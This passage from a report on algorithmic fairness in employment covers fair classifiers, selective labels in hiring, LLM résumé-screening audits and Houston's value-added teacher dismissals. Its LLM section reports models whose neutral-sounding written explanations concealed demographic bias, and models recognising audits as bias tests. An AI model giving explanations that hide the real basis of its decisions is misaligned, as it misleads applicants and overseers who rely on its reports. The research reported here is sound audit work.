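The loop checks the final predictions, and Kamishima and colleagues think this explains much of the method's success. Fair probabilities do not guarantee fair decisions, but many other methods try to make the probabilities fair and assume that fair decisions will follow. Suppose ten men each have a probability of 0.6, while six women have a probability of 1 and four have 0. Both groups average 0.6, but with a cut-off of 0.5, all ten men receive a positive prediction and only six women do. When Kamishima and colleagues changed two other methods to take account of the final decisions, both became much fairer.

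Separate models can still learn bias from performance ratings. Suppose the ten women whom managers marked down all worked part-time. Part-time work would then be associated with lower ratings among women too, and the women's model would learn to penalise it. The adjustment would still give more women positive predictions, but the additional ones would tend to go to full-time women, whom the managers had rated fairly.

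### A hidden fair label

The third approach tries to work out which individuals received the wrong label. It adds a latent variable to the model, meaning one that exists but that nobody has recorded. Here the latent variable, L, is the label each person would have received without discrimination. With C as the recorded label, S as sex and A₁ to Aₙ as the other features, the model is

P(C, L, S, A₁, …, Aₙ) = P(L) × P(S) × P(C | L, S) × P(A₁ | L, S) × … × P(Aₙ | L, S)

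P(L) doesn't depend on sex, so the model assumes that women and men deserve high ratings equally often. It also assumes that discrimination occurred at random among people of the same sex with the same fair label.

Verwer and Calders keep the total number of positive labels constant here too. The invented firm gave high ratings to 90 of its 200 employees, so each sex should have 45 fair high labels. To get there, five women must move up and five men down. The program leaves highly rated women and low-rated men as they are, because changing their labels would widen the gap.

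To find the most likely candidates, the program uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. In the expectation step, it estimates each uncertain person's chance of deserving a high rating. Five of the 60 women without a high rating deserve one, so the odds for each start at 5 to 55. If a woman's features are six times as common among women who deserve a high rating as among those who don't, her odds rise to 30 to 55, a probability of 35%.

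In the maximisation step, the program recalculates the model with her counted as 0.35 of a person with a high label and 0.65 of a person without one. The new proportions change everyone's probabilities, so the program repeats the expectation and maximisation steps until the figures barely change.

The hidden-label model is the only one of the three methods that explicitly estimates who was discriminated against, but it performed poorly. Calders and Verwer tested all three on real data and on artificial data with known fair labels. They generated the artificial data from the hidden-label model, which should have favoured it. Even so, separate models did best on both kinds of data, reaching zero discrimination with high accuracy. When fitting the hidden-label model, expectation-maximisation often moved to solutions that were less accurate and more discriminatory than ones it had found earlier,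 and they could not explain why.

### If the groups do not perform alike

All three methods aim for equal rates, which is the right target only if women and men perform equally well. The firm gave high ratings to 50 men and 40 women. This could mean that 50 women perform well and managers marked down ten of them, or that only 40 women do and the ratings are correct. The table counts the errors a classifier would make about people's actual work, assuming it always picks the most deserving people in each group.

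| Predicted high | If 50 women perform well | If 40 women perform well |
|---|---|---|
| 50 men and 40 women (no correction) | 10 errors | 0 errors |
| 45 men and 45 women (same total) | 10 errors | 10 errors |
| 50 men and 50 women (women raised only) | 0 errors | 10 errors |

If the ratings are correct, either correction adds ten errors. If they are biased, raising only the women's number removes every error. Calders and Verwer's rule of keeping the total constant still leaves ten errors, as many as before, because it accepts only five of the ten wrongly rejected women and wrongly rejects five men who perform well. The errors now fall equally on both sexes, which may be fairer. The rule assumes that bias transferred high ratings from women to men, but these managers only took high ratings away from women.

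The employer can't tell from the ratings which column describes the firm, because the data are identical in both. It needs other evidence, such as output measured independently of the manager. At the retail chain that Benson, Li and Shue studied, the available sales figures supported women's higher performance ratings, so imposing equal rates on those ratings would have lowered the predictions for women without good reason. There would have been some justification for correcting the chain's ratings of employees' potential, which underpredicted women's later performance.

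Equal rates can also be too crude a target when a legitimate factor, such as experience, explains part of a gap. An employer could instead compare women and men with the same experience. But experience may itself reflect earlier discrimination, which this comparison would hide.

### The law on treating groups differently

Each of Calders and Verwer's methods requires a person's sex as an input to make a prediction. They acknowledge that this is positive discrimination, which is illegal in several countries, but consider it a lesser evil than knowingly using a classifier that discriminates against women.

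US law is particularly restrictive. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to use different cut-offs on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin when they select people for jobs or promotion. An employer who shortlisted women at 0.30 and men at 0.50 would be taking an obvious risk, although a lawyer might argue that a classifier trained on appraisals isn't an employment-related test.

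An analyst can reduce the bias by using sex only during training. Kamiran and Calders correct the training data before the classifier learns from it. One way is to weight each record by the share of records that would have its combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the share that actually have it.

At the invented firm, half of the employees are women and 45% of employees have a high rating, so highly rated women should make up 22.5% of the records. They make up only 20%, so each receives a weight of 1.125, while each highly rated man receives 0.9. The weighted data then contain the equivalent of 45 high ratings for each sex. The finished classifier can apply one cut-off to everyone without knowing their sex.

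This may be easier to defend in court, but sex still determines the weights. It also does not guarantee equal predictions, because the classifier can pick up remaining differences through other features. The weights rest on the same assumption that the two groups perform equally well.

### Newer methods and tools for personnel staff

Later researchers have improved on the original methods but still rely on that assumption. *Tuning Fairness by Balancing Target Labels* (2018) also replaces the recorded labels with hidden ones, but for other kinds of classifier, and it proves limits on how far the new labels can differ from the old.

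*Learning Fair Naive Bayes Classifiers by Discovering and Eliminating Discrimination Patterns* (2019) keeps naive Bayes and applies a stricter standard than demographic parity, one that also covers cases where some of a person's features are missing. In 10-fold cross-validation, its method matched the recorded labels more often than Calders and Verwer's separate models. On the census data and a German dataset, it also did better than ordinary naive Bayes, so making a classifier fairer doesn't always make it less accurate on those labels.

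Few personnel departments would program any of this themselves. They are more likely to use automated machine-learning tools, which choose and tune a model for people without training in data science. *Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025), a doctoral thesis in business administration, tested eight of these tools on public hiring data. Four were code libraries, including AutoGluon and PyCaret, and four had graphical interfaces, including DataRobot and Dataiku. Narayanan also used the tools as a non-expert would, trying to find bias, correct it and produce a report for an audit.

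Users of the tools had to do most of that work themselves. Only a few tools displayed fairness warnings, and most gave users no meaningful way to adjust fairness settings. They offered little help in finding proxies, and very few had a dashboard that compared results between groups. The code libraries were especially weak on this, so their users often had to write extra code or add another library.

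Better dashboards would help employers notice unequal selection rates, but they would not fix biased labels. Narayanan's measures included equalised odds, which requires every group to have the same recall and the same false positive rate. The classifier that copied its managers' ratings would meet this requirement, because a dashboard would show recall of 100% and a false positive rate of zero for both women and men.

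## Screening applicants when only those hired can be observed

Corrections such as reweighting start from data in which everyone has a label, even if managers' bias has distorted some of the labels. In hiring, most applicants have no label, because an employer can't observe how the people it rejected would have performed. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that exist only for people whom earlier decisions let through.

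Suppose 400 university graduates and 100 vocational college graduates apply to a firm. The firm hires 40 of the university graduates, 24 of whom do well, and two of the vocational graduates, neither of whom does well. A classifier trained on these 42 people will estimate the chance of good performance at 60% for university graduates and 0% for vocational graduates (25% with add-one smoothing).

Suppose that 70 of the 100 college graduates would have done well. Two people picked at random from the 100 would both disappoint about 9% of the time, so the firm was just unlucky. But if it follows the classifier, it will stop hiring from the college and never learn that most of the graduates would have done well. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because if the classifier overrated college graduates, the firm would hire more of them and soon see poor results.

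An accuracy test won't reveal the problem, because the test set also consists of people the firm hired, nearly all of them university graduates. The few college graduates in it may not be typical of the college's applicants. If recruiters hired them only when they had outstanding references, and the file doesn't record references, a classifier would overrate the college's other applicants.

### Recruiting at a Fortune 500 firm

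In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied this problem at a large US company that recruits for consulting, financial analysis and data science. Their data covered 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants without an interview, and nine out of ten interviews didn't lead to a hire. Interviews take skilled employees away from other work, so the firm had good reason to choose interviewees better.

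The researchers predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, meaning that the firm would make an offer and the applicant would accept. They trained their first models on the 2,617 of 48,719 applicants whom the firm had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. The models then selected as many of the 39,947 later applicants as the recruiters had.

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires. The firm hired about 0.6% of applicants. If these proportions held in the training years, the models had around 290 hires to learn from, fewer than 15 of them Black or Hispanic.

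Some software vendors avoid the shortage of labels by predicting the recruiter's decision instead, or by counting everyone who wasn't interviewed as a failure. Every applicant then has a label, but the model learns to copy the recruiters, including their mistakes. Li and colleagues rejected both shortcuts for this reason.

### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

Their standard supervised model scores applicants by their predicted chance of being hired. The alternative, an upper confidence bound (UCB) model, adds a bonus for applicants about whom the data reveal little:

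score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B

B = √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

Here x is the list of an applicant's features, x̄ is the average, and V is a matrix that measures how much the features vary in the training data. B is large for applicants who differ from the average in ways that are rare in the training data. The multiplier 1.96 is standard for a 95% margin of error, so the score is roughly the highest estimate consistent with the data.

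In the invented firm, the only feature is whether someone went to the college, so V is the sum of squared deviations from the average. With two college graduates among 42 people, the bonus, 1.96 × B, is 1.35 for a college graduate and 0.07 for a university graduate. Their total scores are 1.35 and 0.67, so the college graduate now ranks first. (Scores can exceed 1 because they are used only to rank people.) If the firm then hired 18 more college graduates and nobody else, the bonus for college graduates would fall to 0.36, and their ranking would depend much more on how they had performed.

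The method comes from research on bandit problems, named after slot machines. A gambler has to divide plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that have barely been tried but might pay better. The standard model is like a gambler who always plays the machine with the best record.

### Whom each method selected

Li and colleagues compared the recruiters' choices with those of the two models. The hire rate is the share of selected people whom the firm hired, or would have hired after an interview.

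| Method | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hire rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% (observed) |
| Standard supervised model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimated) |
| UCB model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimated) |

Both models appear to select much stronger candidates than the recruiters did, but the standard model more than halves the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected, while the UCB model more than doubles it. The UCB model was not instructed to increase diversity. It gave Black and Hispanic applicants slightly larger exploration bonuses on average, partly because they were rarer in the data and partly because of other features correlated with race and ethnicity.

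The UCB model used race, ethnicity and sex as features, which is legally doubtful. When Li and colleagues removed them, the Black and Hispanic share of the applicants selected fell from 24% to 14%, which was still higher than under the recruiters. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Asian applicants had received low bonuses because they were very common in this applicant pool, but without the demographic features, their work and educational backgrounds made them look more unusual.

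A quota did less well. When the researchers made the standard model select in proportion to the applicant pool within each batch of 100, its estimated hire rate dropped to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. The model had to select about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every batch, even when a batch had no strong candidates or several.

### Estimating outcomes for people nobody interviewed

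The recruiters' 10% was observed among people the firm interviewed, but the models' 32% and 27% are estimates, because recruiters had rejected many of the people the models selected. Li and colleagues handled the missing outcomes in three ways.

They began with interviewed applicants, whose outcomes they knew. They trained another model to imitate the recruiters and compared the top half of its ranking with the top half of the standard model's. The firm hired 7.5% of the applicants whom only the imitation ranked in the top half, and 16.7% of those whom only the standard model did. The UCB model did about as well as the standard model when compared with the imitation. But everyone in this comparison had already passed the recruiters' screening, and recruiters may be good at removing hopeless applicants even if they can't rank the rest.

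The estimates in the table come from reweighting, in which interviewed applicants stand in for similar applicants who weren't interviewed. Suppose recruiters interview 5% of applicants with a certain combination of features, and an algorithm would select every applicant with that combination. Each interviewed person then counts as 20. If the firm interviewed five of these applicants and hired one, the assumption is that it would have hired 20 if it had interviewed all 100.

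This works only if the five were typical of the hundred. Recruiters could see which university an applicant had attended, for instance, while the researchers' data recorded only broader facts such as the university's rank. If recruiters used such details to pick the best five, the real number of hires would be well below 20.

The firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters were good at using information missing from the data, the applicants who got past a strict recruiter should have done better in interviews than those who got past a lenient one, but they didn't. This suggests that recruiters had no such skill with the average applicant, though they might still be good at spotting the best people of a type they seldom interview. The UCB model favours unusual applicants, so its estimate depends more on such cases.

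Random assignment also made it possible to study borderline applicants, whom a lenient recruiter would interview and a strict one would not. The firm hired 8.5% of those with above-median UCB scores and 6.3% of those with lower scores. For the standard model, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Both differences favour the algorithms, but they are smaller than their margins of error and far smaller than the gap between 10% and 27% or 32%. However, borderline applicants with above-median scores are a weaker group than an algorithm's top choices.

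The missing outcomes also affected the models' learning. After each batch of 100 applicants, the researchers could add to the training data only people whom both the model and the recruiters had selected. Suppose the UCB model selected 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed only the best five. The model would learn from those five and go on overrating theatre graduates. The researchers saw no sign of learning over the 16 months of real data. In simulations where they made one group's applicants steadily better, the UCB model detected the improvement sooner than the standard model.

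Being hired is also an imperfect measure of performance, because it depends on interviewers' judgements, which can be biased just as managers' ratings can. The firm had performance ratings only for people it hired, and the 296 rated applicants, out of nearly 49,000 in the training data, were too few to train a model on. Among the hires with usable ratings, those whom recruiters were most likely to interview were less likely to get the top rating, while higher scores from the algorithms were weakly associated with getting it.

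The study provides strong evidence that the standard model would have reduced the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, because the firm knew the race and ethnicity of all applicants, including those it didn't interview. The size of the improvement in quality is much less certain. To measure it directly, a firm would have to let the algorithms decide whom to interview from a randomly selected group of applicants and record the results.

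### Amazon's résumé-ranking tool

Both models from Li and colleagues selected more women than the recruiters did. Amazon's experimental recruiting tool did the opposite, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project.

A team of about a dozen in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations to rate applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from some 50,000 terms in past applicants' résumés, most of which came from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool wasn't gender-neutral for software developers and other technical jobs, since it penalised terms such as "women's" and the names of two women's colleges.

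Amazon edited the models to treat terms such as "women's" neutrally, but they could still discriminate in other ways. They gave little weight to skills that most technical applicants had, such as knowing a programming language, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Finding every ordinary word that men use slightly more often is much harder than deleting "women's" from a list of 50,000 terms.

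Dastin doesn't report which outcome the models predicted, so it isn't clear how much selective labels contributed. The tool also had problems unrelated to gender, often recommending unqualified people and producing almost random results. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

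### When managers overrule a job test

The failure of one tool doesn't show that employers would do better to rely on managers' judgement. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) found good evidence for a job test at 15 firms hiring for a simple service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour at work. The test provider's algorithm then used correlations between earlier answers and later performance to rate applicants green (48%), yellow (32%) or red (20%).

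The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired at the same location before and after, while allowing for general changes over time. Their data covered nearly 266,000 hires. This design largely avoids the problem of missing outcomes because the researchers were comparing one set of hires with another and didn't need to estimate how rejected applicants would have done.

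People hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer. The test also raised the chance of staying at least a year by 7.5 percentage points. Longer stays matter in this job because half of the workers leave within 99 days and spend several weeks of that time in paid training.

Managers saw the ratings but could ignore them. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant while one with a better rating (green is best, then yellow, then red) went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if they had overruled the test because they noticed something it missed. A one-standard-deviation increase in a manager's exception rate was associated with job stays about 6% shorter, even when managers were compared with others at the same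 location who had similar applicants.

Some applicants whom managers passed over were hired at the same location in a later month, so their outcomes, which are usually missing for rejected applicants, can be observed. Green applicants who were first passed over for red ones stayed about 14% longer than those red applicants. Green applicants who were first passed over for yellow ones stayed only 4% longer than those yellow applicants, a difference that could be due to chance.

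Hoffman and colleagues could not see who was offered a job, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. This is less likely in groups with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy, and the results were similar when they looked only at those groups. The managers also weren't assigned at random to make many or few exceptions, and some may have had weaker applicants in ways the data don't record.

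Employees who stay longer don't necessarily work better. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires. The test had no clear effect on output, and managers who made more exceptions didn't hire more productive people. The study examined the quality of hires and does not establish whether the test was fair to protected groups. Its results may not apply to complex jobs, where an interview could reveal more, or to managers who go on to supervise the people they hire and can learn from their mistakes.

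### Language models that score résumés

An employer can use a language model to assess résumés without training it on the employer's own records. Researchers usually test such models by submitting the same résumé under different names and checking whether the assessment changes, a method taken from field experiments on human employers. The test needs no performance data, because identical qualifications should get the same assessment however good the applicant really is. Without that data, though, it can't show whether the model selects good employees.

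Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applicants with distinctively Black or White names. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether to call the applicant. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most later models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts after 2023 to train models to behave well changed the direction of the bias, but they did not test this explanation, and one model from 2023 is weak evidence about other models of that period.

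Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found gaps in the same direction, but only under some conditions. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet showed little bias when a simple prompt told them not to discriminate. The researchers then kept the instructions against bias but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates favoured Black and female applicants by up to 12 percentage points.

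Removing names wasn't enough to prevent this. The models' decisions also changed when an applicant belonged to an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black institutions, rather than Georgetown or Emory. Their written explanations sounded neutral and didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the models' internal calculations. They identified the patterns of activity that distinguish Black from White and male from female applicants and set them to a midpoint, which usually reduced the gaps to less than one point. An employer can do this only with access to the model's internals, which commercial providers don't normally give.

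Other audits differ on the direction of bias. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in twelve versions each. Every model gave the male version a higher average salary, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Part of this gap came from wording, because the researchers described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic". When 300 résumés used the same descriptions for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

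This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, because a model could be more likely to select a woman for an interview and still suggest a lower salary for her. Findings on race are harder to reconcile. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by An and colleagues in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones.

One possible explanation is that the results depend on how researchers ask the question. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the same applications in three formats: a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, and a ranking of four candidates. They tested hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference after they corrected for multiple testing.

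In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as the largest racial difference they measured, or more. When all four candidates had otherwise identical applications, the models always ranked them as equal, whether they differed in race or only in a hobby. Their responses usually described both comparisons as tests of bias. An audit that looks so much like a test may therefore reveal little about how a model treats real applicants. To address this, Vohra and Ravikiran also mixed applications of different quality, and still found no clear racial gap in the hiring rankings.

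Vohra and Ravikiran's result is compatible with Karvonen and Marks's, who also found little bias with simple prompts. They kept their own prompts minimal and used only 12 basic profiles in each field, so they did not test whether the newer models would change their answers once a prompt described a particular company. An employer that wants to know how its own screening treats applicants has to test the model, prompt and job postings it actually uses, and repeat the test whenever one of them changes.

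## Houston's use of test-score models to dismiss teachers

From the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District, the largest in Texas, appraised teachers partly on their pupils' test scores. It used the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a statistical model owned by the software company SAS, and treated low EVAAS scores as grounds for ending contracts. Teachers sued, and in 2017 a federal court let their case go ahead because the teachers had no way to check whether their scores were right.

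### From bonuses to dismissals

Houston first used EVAAS to award bonuses. *The SAS Education Value-Added Assessment System* (Amrein-Beardsley and Collins, 2012) reports that the district started its bonus scheme in 2007 and paid SAS about $500,000 a year. In spring 2011 the district declined to renew the contracts of 221 teachers. Nobody outside the district has established how many of these decisions were due to EVAAS, though some later accounts attribute all 221 to it. A union official put the number above 100, and the district did not respond when Amrein-Beardsley and Collins requested the figure.

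The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes the formal role that the new appraisal system gave the scores. Pupils' results made up 50% of a teacher's appraisal at first and 30% in 2014–15. The rest came from classroom practice and professional conduct. In 2012 the district added low value-added scores to its list of reasons for not renewing a contract. It also aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, but it fell far short, since only 20% to 25% of them left in each of the next few years.

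### How a value-added score works

A value-added score estimates how much a teacher raised or lowered pupils' test results compared with the average teacher. The model predicts each pupil's result from earlier results, and the teacher's score is the average difference between the actual and predicted results.

SAS describes two main versions of EVAAS in a white paper. One of them predicts a score like this:

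predicted score = average + b₁ × (earlier score 1 − its average) + b₂ × (earlier score 2 − its average) + …

The weights, b₁ and so on, come from the records of all pupils who took the test. Suppose the average in maths is 50 and the weights are 0.6 for last year's maths, 0.2 for last year's reading and 0.1 for maths the year before. A pupil who was 10 points above average in last year's maths, 5 above in reading and average in maths the year before has a predicted score of 50 + 6 + 1 + 0, or 57. If the pupil scores 54, the difference between the actual and predicted scores is −3.

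The other version suits subjects tested every year. It measures whether a teacher's pupils kept their position in the statewide distribution of scores, and it accounts for the effects of their earlier teachers. Both versions can split responsibility for a pupil between two teachers, for instance 80% to one and 20% to the other. Both also use shrinkage, which pulls each teacher's estimate towards the average, more strongly when the teacher has few pupils.

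SAS divided each Houston teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of how far the score could be off by chance. The resulting index had five ratings. An index of 2 or more was "well above" average, and one below −2 was "well below". An index from −1 up to 1 counted as no detectable difference.

### One class of 20 pupils

Ana Ruiz, a hypothetical teacher, has a class of 20. Eighteen pupils score an average of 1 point below their predicted scores. The other two, who were ill on test day, each score 21 points below theirs. The differences total −60 points, so the average difference is −3. If individual pupils typically miss their predicted scores by 8 points, the standard error of that average is 8 ÷ √20, or about 1.8 points.

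| Pupils in the calculation | Average difference | Standard error | Index | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | −3.0 | 1.8 | −1.7 | Below |
| Without the two who were ill | −1.0 | 1.9 | −0.5 | No detectable difference |
| All 20, plus one pupil from another class | −3.6 | 1.7 | −2.05 | Well below |

The last row contains a data error that links Ruiz to a pupil she never taught, who scored 15 points below prediction. That one pupil moves her into the group Houston counted as ineffective. The example leaves out shrinkage, which would bring all three indexes closer to zero, but a single pupil could still move a teacher near a cut-off across it.

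The district's cut-off of −2 gave teachers some protection against being penalised for an unlucky class. If the standard error captured all year-to-year variation, an average teacher would score below −2 only about 2% of the time.

### How much scores change from year to year

The standard error doesn't capture everything. Amrein-Beardsley and Collins obtained the records of four teachers whose contracts Houston did not renew in 2011. These cases aren't representative, because the teachers' lawyer had hired Amrein-Beardsley as an expert witness. One of the four had the following index scores:

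| | 2006–07 | 2007–08 | 2008–09 | 2009–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade taught | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Maths | −2.03 | +0.68 | +0.16 | +3.46 |
| Reading | −1.15 | −0.96 | +2.03 | +1.81 |
| Language arts | +1.12 | −0.49 | −1.77 | −0.20 |
| Science | +2.37 | −3.45 | | |
| Social studies | +0.91 | −2.39 | | |
| Bonus | $3,400 | $700 | $3,700 | $0 |

Three of the 16 scores are above 2 and three are below −2. For an average teacher, chance differences between pupils would produce fewer than one score that far from zero. Her teaching may have varied, but she also taught different grades, and in one year she was the official teacher of only about half the pupils who counted towards her score.

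Larger studies also find that teachers' scores change a good deal from year to year. McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues (2009), in *The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates*, studied maths teachers in five Florida districts. The correlation between one year's score and the next was 0.2 to 0.5 in elementary schools and 0.3 to 0.7 in middle schools. Between 30% and 60% of the variation in scores came from noise in pupils' results. In elementary schools, only about half of the remaining variation persisted from year to year.

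If noise makes up 40% of the variation in scores, for example, 30% reflects lasting differences between teachers and the remaining 30% reflects temporary changes, such as a disruptive pupil or a better year. Averaging two years of scores raises the lasting share from 30% to about 46%, so waiting for a second year gives an employer a much better measure of a teacher's lasting performance.

McCaffrey and colleagues also cite a Chicago study that followed teachers in the lowest quarter of scores. A year later, 36% were still in that quarter, but 35% had moved into the top half. Some of those who moved up may have been weak teachers who had a lucky second year. But a district that dismissed the bottom quarter after one year would still lose many teachers who were not weak.

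*All Sizzle and No Steak* (Amrein-Beardsley and Geiger, 2017) analysed more than 1,700 Houston teachers over three years and reported that over 65% moved by two or more of the five ratings "from one year to the next". This is unlikely to be true of a single pair of years, because only 48% would move that far if the five ratings were equally common and assigned at random, and the paper found a moderate correlation between years. The figure more likely counts teachers who moved that far at least once in the three years. Random ratings would give 72% on that measure, so the actual ratings were still very unstable.

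### Whether scores depend on the pupils

Houston teachers told Amrein-Beardsley and Collins that some classes made a good score almost impossible. They dreaded the grade in which pupils still learning English moved into English-only classrooms. Teachers of gifted pupils also found it hard to score well, because children who already score near the maximum can't improve much. SAS and the district's head of personnel both acknowledged that this ceiling affected some teachers. One teacher described a principal who swapped two science teachers between the sixth and eighth grades, after which the high scores went to the other teacher. This anecdote suggests that the scores depended partly on which classes a teacher was given.

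Amrein-Beardsley and Geiger found higher EVAAS scores in schools with fewer poor pupils, minority pupils and English learners. Either EVAAS underrated teachers in the other schools, or better teachers worked in the more advantaged ones. They favour the first explanation. The journal version, *Methodological Concerns About the Education Value-Added Assessment System*, concludes more cautiously that EVAAS was "possibly" more biased than other models.

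After Houston stopped using EVAAS, the share of "Highly Effective" teachers was still more than twice as high in the most affluent fifth of schools as in the poorest fifth, according to Houston ISD's *Teacher Appraisal and Development System End of Year Report, 2019-2020* (2021). This gives some support to the second explanation, though classroom observers may also favour teachers with easier classes.

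SAS argues that a pupil's earlier results already reflect any lasting influence of family background. SAS's *Topics in Value-Added Modeling* cites a 2004 study, co-written by SAS staff, in which demographic data added little once the model used all past scores. But a long test history can't fully account for something new, such as a pupil's first year of lessons in English only. SAS's Texas model now adjusts for the economic level of pupils' neighbourhoods and for whether a school is rural (SAS, 2024). SAS considers these adjustments a policy choice rather than a statistical necessity.

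If a model underrates teachers at certain schools, and minority teachers more often work at those schools, it will disproportionately underrate minority teachers. This would be label bias even if no manager were prejudiced. The Houston lawsuit did not make this argument.

### The case for using the scores

The best evidence for value-added scores comes from *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers* (2011), in which Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff linked school records for 2.5 million children to tax data. They tested the scores using facts about parents from the tax data that value-added models normally lack, and found no evidence of bias. Pupils whose teacher scored one standard deviation higher in a single grade earned about 1% more at age 28.

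In a later version, *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014) also found that pupils of high-scoring teachers were more likely to attend college and less likely to have children as teenagers. They estimated that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would raise a class's lifetime income by about $250,000 in present value, or $10,000 per pupil in a class of 25. If they are right, keeping an ineffective teacher also harms people, whether or not the district measures teachers' performance.

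This is strong evidence that the scores contain real information about teachers on average. It doesn't validate EVAAS in Houston, because Chetty and colleagues estimated their own scores from other data. A district also has only a noisy estimate of each teacher's effect, so it will place some teachers in the bottom 5% who don't belong there. Experts in the lawsuit disagreed, with Friedman and the economist Thomas Kane testifying for the district and Amrein-Beardsley and the economist Jesse Rothstein testifying for the teachers (Ravitch, 2017, *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*).

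The main alternative, a principal's rating, has the same weaknesses as other managers' ratings. Amrein-Beardsley and Collins accept that classroom observation scores are often inflated, which is partly why districts wanted a more objective measure. But some Houston teachers said principals were changing observation ratings to match EVAAS scores. The district denied having such a policy, and the court left the question open. If principals did this, the appraisal counted the same evidence twice, and a teacher with a wrong EVAAS score lost the one rating that might have contradicted it.

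### The 2017 ruling

The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union with over 6,100 members, and several individual teachers sued the district in 2014. They asked the court to stop the district from using EVAAS scores to end contracts. The district asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. On 4 May 2017, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith granted the request on every claim except one.

| Claim | The teachers' argument | Result |
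|---|---|---|
| Procedural due process | Teachers can't check their scores, so they can't properly contest a dismissal | Survived |
| Substantive due process (rationality) | The scores have no rational connection with effective teaching | Failed |
| Substantive due process (vagueness) | The system doesn't tell teachers how to earn a better score | Failed |
| Equal protection | Principals had to align their ratings with a flawed score | Failed |

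The rationality claim failed because the legal standard is very easy for a government to meet. A Tennessee court had earlier said that judging teachers by whether the local baseball team had a winning season would fail it. EVAAS was clearly better than that, and Rothstein had conceded that its scores correlate with teachers' effects on test results. Judge Smith held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools".

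The surviving claim concerned procedure. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking property without due process of law, and a teacher's contract can create a property interest in the job. Under earlier rulings, a public school must tell a teacher the reason for dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error.

Houston's teachers couldn't verify their scores. SAS treated its software as a trade secret and withheld it from both the teachers and the district, and the district did not audit the scores. Rothstein had far more access to the code than any teacher and still couldn't reproduce the scores. The district had also told teachers that it wouldn't recalculate an individual score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change everyone else's results. Judge Smith concluded that no teacher could verify one score without the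 data behind all of them.

The ruling relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. An appeals court overturned the dismissals because the samples no longer existed and the controllers couldn't have them retested. The court didn't consider it enough that they knew how the laboratory worked and could question its director. Judge Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because drug tests are routine and widely accepted, while experts still disputed whether EVAAS measured teachers' effectiveness.

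The district objected that a hearing officer could give the score little weight. Judge Smith found this implausible because the district's goal was to remove 85% of the teachers with ineffective scores. He also rejected the argument that due process would force SAS to publish its secrets, because the district could stop using a secret score for such decisions.

The ruling allowed the claim to go to trial, but the two sides settled before trial in October 2017. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as teachers can't independently test or challenge the scores, according to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national union. It also agreed to set up a panel with teachers to discuss appraisals. The district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016, and it paid $237,000 in legal fees, Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles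 Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*.

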